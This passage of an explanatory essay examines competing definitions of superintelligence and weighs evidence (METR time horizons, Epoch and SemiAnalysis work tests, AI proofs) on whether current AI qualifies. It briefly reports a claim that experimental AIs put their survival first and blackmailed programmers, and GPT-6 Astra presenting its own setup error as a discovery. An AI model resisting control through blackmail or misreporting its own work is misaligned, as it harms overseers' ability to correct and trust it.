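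A year later, in SoftBank's *It all began with a photo*, Son told shareholders that ASI means AI that "surpasses the human brain". This definition is weaker than Bostrom's because it requires only a small lead and doesn't specify any fields. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) restored the large lead by describing AI that will "far surpass human intelligence". He added that ASI must be "guided by wisdom" and work in harmony with human morality. Bostrom also counted wisdom among the fields, but he thought a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Son's wording would exclude a machine that harmed people, however intelligent it was.

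Son also wrote that the "brain computer" SoftBank described in 2010 is "precisely what is now called ASI". He said SoftBank had imagined computers that learn and think on their own and connect to robots. A machine could do that and still be less intelligent than people.

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gave a speech about ASI in September 2025. ChinaTalk (2025) called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea, after years of more cautious talk about AI as a useful tool. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu defined ASI as intelligence that "surpasses human cognition and is capable of self-iteration and evolution". This is weaker than Bostrom's definition because any lead over human cognition would count, but it also requires a superintelligence to be able to improve itself, which Bostrom's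 does not.

Wu described three stages in which AI learns from humans, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He said AI is now in the second stage. He argued that AI needs raw data from the world, as well as what people have written about it, to reach the third. For example, a carmaker's AI mostly has surveys of drivers to work from, but with all the data from the vehicles themselves, it might design a much better car than any human team.

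In that speech, Wu said AGI appeared inevitable, which implies that it had not yet arrived. Six weeks later, at a conference in Wuzhen, he named the stages "intelligent emergence", AGI and ASI, according to Zhang (2025). Zhang's article describes AGI as "a present reality". If the second stage still referred to the present, AGI had moved from the future to the present because Wu renamed the stages.

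### Why executives moved on from "AGI"

Several of these executives had earlier talked about AGI. Son was still using that term in October 2023, when he predicted AGI within ten years (Fortune, 2023). In July 2025, *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, described a general drift towards the term "superintelligence".

AGI may now seem too close to serve as a distant goal. Son's reasoning supports this. He argued in 2024 that people don't need to change how they live unless AI is massively smarter than they are. Wu likewise called AGI a beginning and ASI the next destination. This explanation fits Meta less well because, in Siegler's view, Meta had shown little interest in AGI before its Llama models ran into trouble.

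The vagueness of "AGI" probably doesn't explain the switch to "superintelligence", because executives who wanted a clearer term would presumably have defined it, and neither Zuckerberg nor Safe Superintelligence did. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and in 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to the journalist Steven Levy that the standards were vague. Altman also found the vagueness useful, because it gave OpenAI's board a lot of control over what happened when AGI arrived.

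That control mattered because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on the term "AGI". In Levy's account, which Siegler quotes, OpenAI could withhold its technology from Microsoft if its board decided that a new model was AGI and the model could earn enough to reward the investors, a figure above $100 billion. Microsoft could contest the board's decision only by suing. Microsoft also had to agree that the model could earn that much, but it couldn't unreasonably refuse.

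The contract also barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and limited how large a model it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft therefore had good reason to avoid calling its plans AGI. Suleyman was already talking about humanist superintelligence in July 2025, while the restrictions still applied. However, the limit on model size applied whatever Microsoft called the model.

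A revised contract later in 2025 let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It also required an independent panel to check any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence*. Microsoft then announced its superintelligence team, keeping that name even though it no longer needed to avoid "AGI". The contract therefore explains the timing of the announcement better than the choice of word, and it can't explain why Meta and Alibaba also used the word. Altman used "superintelligence" more often as the dispute with Microsoft grew, but Siegler noticed that he was soon saying "AGI" quite often again.

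Executives put words like "safe", "personal", "humanist" and "guided by wisdom" beside "superintelligence", and public fear explains those words much better than it explains the switch from "AGI". Suleyman, for example, told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". "Superintelligence" would have been a strange replacement for a term that frightened people, because Bostrom's book had linked it with catastrophe and Fortune's 2023 article on Son associated superintelligent AI with "doomsday warnings".

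The same adjectives help companies distinguish themselves from rivals. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that personal superintelligence was different from what the other labs were doing, and Suleyman introduced his own phrase a few days later. Siegler concluded that without concrete definitions the terms are "just marketing". That fits Meta and Microsoft well but is too sweeping for Son, who gave a reason for looking beyond AGI a year before Meta changed its vocabulary.

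### How newspapers describe it

Journalists reporting these plans have to explain a word that the companies often leave undefined. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) described Microsoft's targets as "hypothetical milestones" beyond AGI. IBM's reference page calls even AGI hypothetical, which implies that anything more capable is hypothetical too.

In its report on Zuckerberg's letter, Fortune (2025) called superintelligence "a vague term" but defined it fairly exactly as AI that vastly surpasses humans in virtually all domains, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The same three examples appear in Bostrom's 1998 definition. This standard is much stricter than the one Zuckerberg had offered, and Fortune's readers could easily have assumed that he was promising to meet it.

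The Washington Times (2025) covered the same letter and acknowledged that definitions differ, but summed them up as AI that can outperform humans "across a variety of tasks". Even a pocket calculator arguably meets that threshold, since it outperforms people at multiplication, long division and square roots.

Other reports treat superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented Microsoft's superintelligence team as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. A *Wall Street Journal* article that Siegler quotes refers to "AI superintelligence, or AGI". Readers of these reports could mistake a forecast of human-level AI for a forecast of ASI.

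### Ministers and a president

The same confusion arose in Britain's House of Lords, where members debated a moratorium on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026 and defined the term in several ways (Hansard, 2026). Lord Strasburger described AI "far superior to the best human brains", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Lord Clement-Jones required it to surpass human intelligence in all domains, but did not specify by how much. Baroness Foster included the danger in her definition, as Son includes the benefits in his. She spoke of systems capable of outsmarting experts, compromising national security and upsetting international stability.

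They also disagreed about whether superintelligence exists. Lord Tarassenko used Google DeepMind's levels to argue that AlphaFold was already a narrow ASI and that general AI was still at the lowest level, "emerging". The Bishop of Hereford said that early experimental examples of "super AI" had already put their own survival first, even threatening their programmers with blackmail.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, talked about "advanced AI" instead. She described the government's testing of AI models and its work with other countries, and said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. "Advanced AI" includes systems that people already use, so she could defend current policy without taking a view on when ASI might arrive.

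Five days later Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was "considerable debate" and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). Berger thanked him and treated his answer as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive within "the next couple of years".

Lord Leong cited "some experts" for the claim that AI "could" exceed human capabilities, and gave a date four years away. He didn't say by how much, or at how many tasks. In the same session, Lord Ranger said "artificial general intelligence—the singularity" would arrive between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Their dates were up to fifteen years apart and may have referred to three different things.

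The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that US President Donald Trump had rejected the idea of AI destroying humanity (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Less than three weeks later, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

In November, according to Reuters, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails on AI as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. His tone had changed, but doubting that AI will destroy humanity is consistent with wanting officials to manage its risks. Naming a task force after superintelligence also doesn't imply that anyone has built it.

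### Four senses of the word

People use "superintelligence" in at least four senses, and different facts make each one true:

- **A research threshold** is a level of ability, as in the definitions of Bostrom and Lord Strasburger. Only evidence about what a machine can do shows whether it has reached the threshold.
- **A company goal** is what Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft are working towards. A company can truthfully say that it is pursuing superintelligence even if nobody ever builds it.
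- **A product label** is a name for something a company sells or plans to sell, such as a personal assistant or a diagnostic program. The company chooses what deserves the name. "AGI" has already gone this way: the chip designer Arm, a SoftBank subsidiary, announced an "AGI CPU" in March 2026.
- **A political danger** is something that governments might prevent or prepare for. They can act before it exists, although a law against it needs a definition.

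Suleyman used the word in all four ways in his 2025 essay. He defined superintelligence as performance far beyond human level, announced a team to pursue a version of it, named a medical product after it and warned that nobody knows how to contain it. If a program matched specialists across all of diagnosis, Microsoft could truthfully advertise "medical superintelligence" in his sense, but ASI in Bostrom's sense might still be far off.

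## Whether today's AI already qualifies

Whether an AI system meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on what its maker calls it. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a March 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, that today's AI qualifies as superintelligent on its abilities alone. Since then, AI systems have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but they have also failed at a good deal of ordinary office work.

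### Smith's four premises

Smith doesn't number his steps, but the argument has four premises:

1. AI now handles language, concepts and patterns about as well as people do.
2. It also has a computer's speed, memory and breadth of knowledge, which far exceed any human's.
3. Together, these abilities let it do mental work that no human can do.
4. No animal or person is best at everything, so AI can be superintelligent even if people are still better at some tasks.

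Smith concludes that AI is already superintelligent. His argument depends on AI combining a computer's speed with the ability to explain what it reads. In 2010, a search engine could find every paper that mentioned a certain protein but couldn't explain what the papers had discovered, while a biologist could explain it but might need years to read them all. Smith points out that current AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions.

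Smith doesn't claim that AI has better judgement than people, and he thinks it may never have. People may already be close to the best possible at tasks such as choosing a restaurant. He gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics but, Smith supposes, would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch.

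### Mathematics that nobody had managed

The second premise is the easiest to accept. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Companies can also run many copies at once. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools) at the same time.

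The superhuman memory in Smith's second premise applies to texts much more than to past events on the job. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) compares a leading model to a consultant whom a firm can hire only once. Each new consultant can read what the previous ones did, but can do only a limited amount of work before another takes over. Smith himself lists long-term memory among the things AI would still need before it could take control of the Earth.

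For the third premise, Smith relied on the Erdős problems, about 1,179 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI tools had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved since the previous October. Most of that help was a thorough search for results that mathematicians had already published, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* that the summer's mathematical results were also less novel than they looked.

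That objection is much harder to make about the results of November. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

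Alpöge's part in the work makes it hard to say what Claude could have done alone. The division of labour is clearer in a result about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest cable layout that joins every house in a village. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without random choices in linear time, so doubling the number of possible links in a large network roughly doubles the work.

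Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described their paper that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Both results support the third premise, but that premise is weak. Smith mentions the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s by having a computer check a very large number of cases. The computer did mental work that people couldn't, but nobody called it superintelligent. Smith can answer that the computer had no language or concepts, but then his conclusion depends on how good today's AI is with language and concepts.

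The third premise also applies to humans, who can still do mental work that current AI can't. If that were enough to qualify, humans and AI would each be superintelligent compared with the other.

### What a time horizon measures

Mathematics is one field. For longer work in software, the best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

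1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and this is the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The curve has this form:

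p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation. METR needed harder tasks because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and it considered results above 16 hours unreliable.

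A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

"Half the time" can also mislead, because a model may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

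Marcus objects that 50% is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he discusses a version of METR's chart on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 16 hours at 50% success. Naam reproduces a chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) on which the same model reached only about four hours at 80% success. If the success rate on a task of t hours is 1/(1 + t/16), which fits both points, the model would succeed on 95% of tasks that take about 50 minutes and 99% of tasks that take about ten minutes. The 99% estimate is only a rough guide, because METR doesn't publish a figure for that level, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

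Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth weaker evidence of a great leap, but it makes the recent growth more impressive.

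The tasks METR leaves out matter most for the question of ASI. Nearly all the tasks in METR's main series are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) lists other differences from real work, which METR's own researchers acknowledge: a computer can mark every answer, the agent never has to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. A time horizon gives almost no evidence about whether a model could calm an angry customer or run a hospital.

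### Real tasks inside AI companies

METR's human testers are also new to the task. Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's figures from its own research staff reflect conditions closer to normal work. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

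Naam sees a contradiction between such figures and METR's. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while forecasts based on METR's results give times more than 30 times as long. The disagreement is mainly about reliability, because the two kinds of evidence may roughly agree at 50% success. If an insider is ten times faster than METR's testers, a task that takes the testers 27 hours would take the insider 2.7 hours, which is in the range where OpenAI's agents succeed a little under half the time.

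The agents' success rates in OpenAI's figures also vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at creating environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. As iXBT notes, staff may also have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved, so the growth since March doesn't measure ability alone.

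People at OpenAI still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Another was confident that they were better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not confident that this advantage would last long.

Companies also have unreleased models, which might be closer to ASI. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

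Human researchers still controlled the work, and AI mostly assisted them. This is strong evidence that AI is very useful in AI research, but weaker evidence that it surpasses the researchers, since a tool can multiply someone's output without being able to do the job alone.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update included tasks that a computer can't grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

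Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet. A model's score is the percentage it meets, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

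Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65%. That score doesn't measure how much of an employee's work either model can do. Suppose an article has 20 requirements and a model meets 13, including the correct length, clear headings and working links. If one of the seven it misses is getting the main finding right, the editor can't publish the article and may need longer to find the mistake than to write a new article.

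GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models rather than a fault in its own setup. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one.

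The November round used newer models, and Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

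In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a serious problem for Smith's argument, because a model that can't tell good work from bad will gain little from producing many drafts at superhuman speed.

Epoch's results may make AI look worse than it is, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If testers drop each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones it fails, however much of the job it has taken over. The test also covers only one organisation. But Epoch asked only whether AI could match a competent employee, and an ASI would have to do far better than that.

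In a broader test, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave models long assignments in 11 fields, including a search through about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* (Under30CEO, 2026) reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The test graded each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so a model that scored zero may still have produced many useful drafts. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but that wouldn't explain the failures in finance and law.

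Smith's first premise is therefore only partly true. AI reads, writes and explains at least as well as most people. It is much less reliable at deciding what is worth doing, or at noticing when a surprising result comes from its own mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same distinction in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" because it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

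### How many weaknesses are too many

Smith's fourth premise is correct but limited. He writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and that his rabbit hears differences between sounds that he can't. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't intelligent. Most definitions of ASI likewise allow a superintelligent system to be worse than humans at some things.

But people are better than rabbits at almost every mental task, and hearing arguably isn't a mental task. AI's weaknesses compared with people include research design, graphic design, finance and law. The premise shows that a few weaknesses needn't disqualify a system, but it doesn't settle whether AI's weaknesses are few, which is the point in dispute.

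Smith might reply that no AI can be far better than people at choosing a restaurant, so a definition that requires a large lead in nearly every field is impossible to meet. That would be a good reason to exclude such tasks from the definition. It wouldn't be a reason to exclude Epoch's tasks, because Epoch's staff did them better than the models, which shows that the models still had room to improve.

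Smith's other reason for accepting unevenness is about power. Humans took over the planet without being better than other animals at everything, so AI might take over from humans in the same way. Smith bets that today's AI could defeat people if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated process for producing AI. If power is the standard, though, his argument implies that AI would be superintelligent once it had those three things, which it doesn't have yet.

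### Brockman and the claim of AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, made the more modest suggestion that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, left out the "could" and reported him as saying that AGI was here.

There is some good evidence that today's AI already qualifies as superintelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out what to do in an unfamiliar environment. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

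According to MindStudio, the foundation's team also warned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026) that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

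Whether Brockman was right depends on which definition of AGI he meant. If AGI means a system that equals the median person on most cognitive tasks, GPT-6 Astra reasonably fits, provided most of those tasks are short and well defined. Under OpenAI's own charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the tests by Epoch and SemiAnalysis are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra doesn't.

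GPT-6 Astra is not an ASI under either reading. Brockman would probably not have called it "AGI" if he had thought it far exceeded people in nearly every field. Two months later, his colleague Noam Brown said that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The mathematics results support that claim, but it could be true even if Smith is wrong to call the whole system superintelligent.

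### Who is moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often complain that critics change the standard whenever AI meets it. Smith writes that a hundred years ago, people would have counted quick calculation and a good memory as intelligence. After computers surpassed everyone at both, people reserved the word "intelligence" for what machines still couldn't do, such as reasoning and conversation. Now that AI can reason and converse, the same people can ask for judgement or taste instead.

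The complaint is fair when a critic has named a test in advance and rejects it after AI passes. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would count as intelligent when it proved a famous conjecture can't reasonably answer the Riemann proof by saying that mathematics was never important. The complaint is also fair against any critic who refuses to name a test. *Obsolete* criticises sceptics for focusing on what "true" thinking is, and recommends asking what AI can do and how quickly that is changing.

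Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 1998 both required ASI to be superior across the board, long before any AI could hold a conversation. A critic who applies their definitions to a 2026 model is using the original standard. Marcus did this in May when he pointed out that METR's chart covers only software and so isn't evidence of broad superintelligence.

In one clear case, researchers who expect ASI, rather than sceptics, raised the standard for it. The Google DeepMind levels of 2023 require a superhuman system to outperform every individual, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. The later paper states the change and explains that it avoids arguments about whether many copies of an AI are one system or several. This differs from raising the standard because a machine has just met it.

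The reverse charge, that enthusiasts lower the standard, applies to Smith. He replaces "far better than people in nearly every field" with "as good as people at language and far better at what computers already did". He is also open about this, and his definition highlights a combination of abilities that the older ones don't single out. But a reader who knows the older definitions and sees only his headline will think he has claimed much more than he argues for.

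Both charges are much weaker if people state a definition and its date before looking at the results. Smith's conclusion is largely true by his own standard but false by Bostrom's.

### The clause that current systems fail

The main research definitions differ in their comparison group and in the size of the lead they require, but current systems fail all of them for the same reason:

| Definition | What current systems have achieved | Clause they fail |
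|---|---|---|
| Good | Surpassing people at some intellectual activities | "All the intellectual activities" |
| Bostrom (1998) | Great strength in one of the fields he names, scientific creativity, at least in mathematics | "Practically every field", including wisdom |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Outperforming everyone at some tasks | Outperforming everyone across a wide range of tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Solving a few problems that had defeated whole research fields | "Virtually all tasks and domains" |

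Social skills, another of Bostrom's fields, are harder to assess because the agent works alone on METR's main tasks. Even a favourable result there wouldn't make today's AI superintelligent, because superintelligence requires more than equalling people in research, design, finance and law, and at present AI often does worse than they do.

The Riemann hypothesis shows that a system can nearly meet one part of the strictest definition while remaining far from the rest. Genewein and colleagues compare a system with tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. By 2010, mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for a century and a half without proving it, although never in such numbers or with such coordination. Claude, working with Alpöge, may therefore have outperformed the imaginary experts on this problem.

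To meet the definition, an AI must reliably achieve the same result on virtually any problem that people might choose. The best current models would still fail to write a research article for Epoch, a task that needs one competent employee rather than 20,000 experts. In June, Genewein and colleagues judged existing models "not yet general enough". The November proofs greatly increased AI's lead in mathematics but did little to widen the range of work in which it leads.

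## Whether a term for something unobserved can be tested

No current system meets the main research definitions of ASI, so the term describes something nobody has observed. That doesn't make the term meaningless. Scientists have often named things before finding them, though they have sometimes searched for decades and found nothing.

### Names for things that may not exist

The American philosopher David Lewis, developing an idea of the mathematician Frank Ramsey, explained how such names work. A theory describes a role, and the name refers to whatever fills it. Nobody has seen an electron directly, for example, but Lewis's method gives the word a meaning in three steps:

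1. List what physicists' theory claims about electrons.
2. Replace the name with "something", as in "Something has a negative charge, attracts protons and flows through wires as an electric current."
3. Define "electron" as the thing that makes this sentence true.

People can understand the sentence in step 2 before they know whether it is true. If nothing makes it true, the name refers to nothing, but the people who used the name still made sense. Lewis also allowed a name to refer to something that fits most of the description.

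The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier predicted two planets, only one of which exists. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune on the night the letter arrived in September 1846, within one degree of the predicted position.

Mercury's orbit didn't match the calculations either, and in 1859 Le Verrier argued that another unknown planet, or a group of small ones, lay between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet that year, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Other astronomers searched for decades, and several thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

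Astronomers understood the predictions of Neptune and Vulcan before they looked for either planet. Galle knew where to point his telescope to find Neptune, and the people searching for Vulcan knew to look inside Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier made both predictions by much the same reasoning, but Vulcan turned out not to exist. Neither a clear description nor the predictor's past success guarantees that the thing described exists.

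The term "ASI" works in the same way. People can understand the sentence "Some AI far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields" now, even though it is apparently false. The phrase "nearly all" allows for some exceptions but doesn't specify how many.

However, Le Verrier proposed planets to explain something that astronomers had already measured. ASI doesn't explain any existing observation, so if nobody ever builds one, nothing will be left unexplained. It is more like an aeroplane in 1880, which people could describe but not yet make. The evidence for and against ASI comes from trends, known limits and partial successes.

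### Which claims can fail

A single superintelligent machine would confirm the claim that ASI will exist some day, but nothing could refute that claim, because it has no deadline. Such a machine would also refute the claim that ASI will never exist, which no amount of waiting could prove.

A testable claim has to rule out something that people could observe. The claim that ASI is coming can do this in three ways:

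- **With a date.** "By the end of 2035, one AI system will outperform the best human teams on at least 95% of a list of tasks published in 2027." The claim fails if the date passes and no system has done it.
- **With a condition.** "If AI systems take over all of a company's AI research, its models will improve at least three times as fast within two years." This can fail only after the condition comes true.
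- **With a necessary step.** "By the end of 2030, an AI will beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections." A machine that far exceeded people in nearly all fields would probably manage this, so repeated failure would be evidence that ASI is not close. Success would not show that ASI exists, because a narrow system might also do it.

The dates and numbers in these examples are arbitrary. What matters is that someone fixes them before seeing the results.

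### The argument from growth

Genewein and colleagues base their case for taking ASI seriously on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in the programs that use it. Three trends increase it:

- Hardware has delivered about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year for six decades.
- Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
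- Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a model needs a third as much computing to reach the same performance.

The trends multiply, because twice as many chips running programs that are twice as efficient do four times the work. Together they give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years at that rate would be a 10-billion-fold increase, so a company that can run one copy of a model today could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

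Small errors in the yearly figures compound over a decade. If the three figures were 1.3, 1.8 and 2, effective compute would grow about 4.7 times a year and reach about five million times today's level after ten years, which is about 1/2,000 of the main estimate.

Investment is the trend least likely to last. If it grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, a company that spends $10 billion on hardware now would have to spend about $95 trillion, which is most of what the world economy produces in a year. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if investment stops growing, and estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

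Cheap access to today's AI would change a great deal, but it wouldn't by itself produce ASI. Extra computing would also have to produce greater and broader ability, and that part of the argument is much less certain. If ability rises in proportion to computing, a tenfold yearly growth in computing will increase ability tenfold a year too, but if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, the same growth will produce only one step a year.

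Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might get from AGI to ASI:

- **Scaling.** Companies keep building larger models with more data and computing. Forecasters can extrapolate from past results here, although the trend may not last.
- **New methods.** Researchers find better ways to design or train AI, perhaps so that it keeps learning from experience after release. Such discoveries are hard to predict.
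- **Groups of AIs.** Each AI stays near human level, but millions of them divide up the work as a company does. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker directly, so the group would need fewer layers of management.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI helps to build better AI, as in Good's intelligence explosion. It could do this by writing better code, by producing better training data or by dividing research among specialists.

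These routes can combine, and if one fails, the others may still work. For example, if single models stopped improving at human level, groups of them might still go further. How much further would depend on how easily the work can be divided.

### What could slow it down

The same report lists seven possible obstacles and a possible way to overcome each, but leaves open how serious they are. Some are shortages, since companies may run out of good training text within this decade and may not find enough money, chips and energy. Training models on simulations or on their own best work can partly replace human text. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess by playing against itself. This works best where a computer can reliably distinguish good results from bad ones.

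Large neural networks may also be unable to reach AGI, and research may get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, also suggests an "abstraction barrier", meaning that an AI trained on human writing may only be able to recombine concepts people have already formed. A model trained on nothing later than early seventeenth-century science would probably not work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

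To get past such a barrier, an AI might have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them by experiment. Faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions, so progress could slow to the pace of laboratory work. The recent AI proofs in mathematics are weak evidence against the barrier, since a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts.

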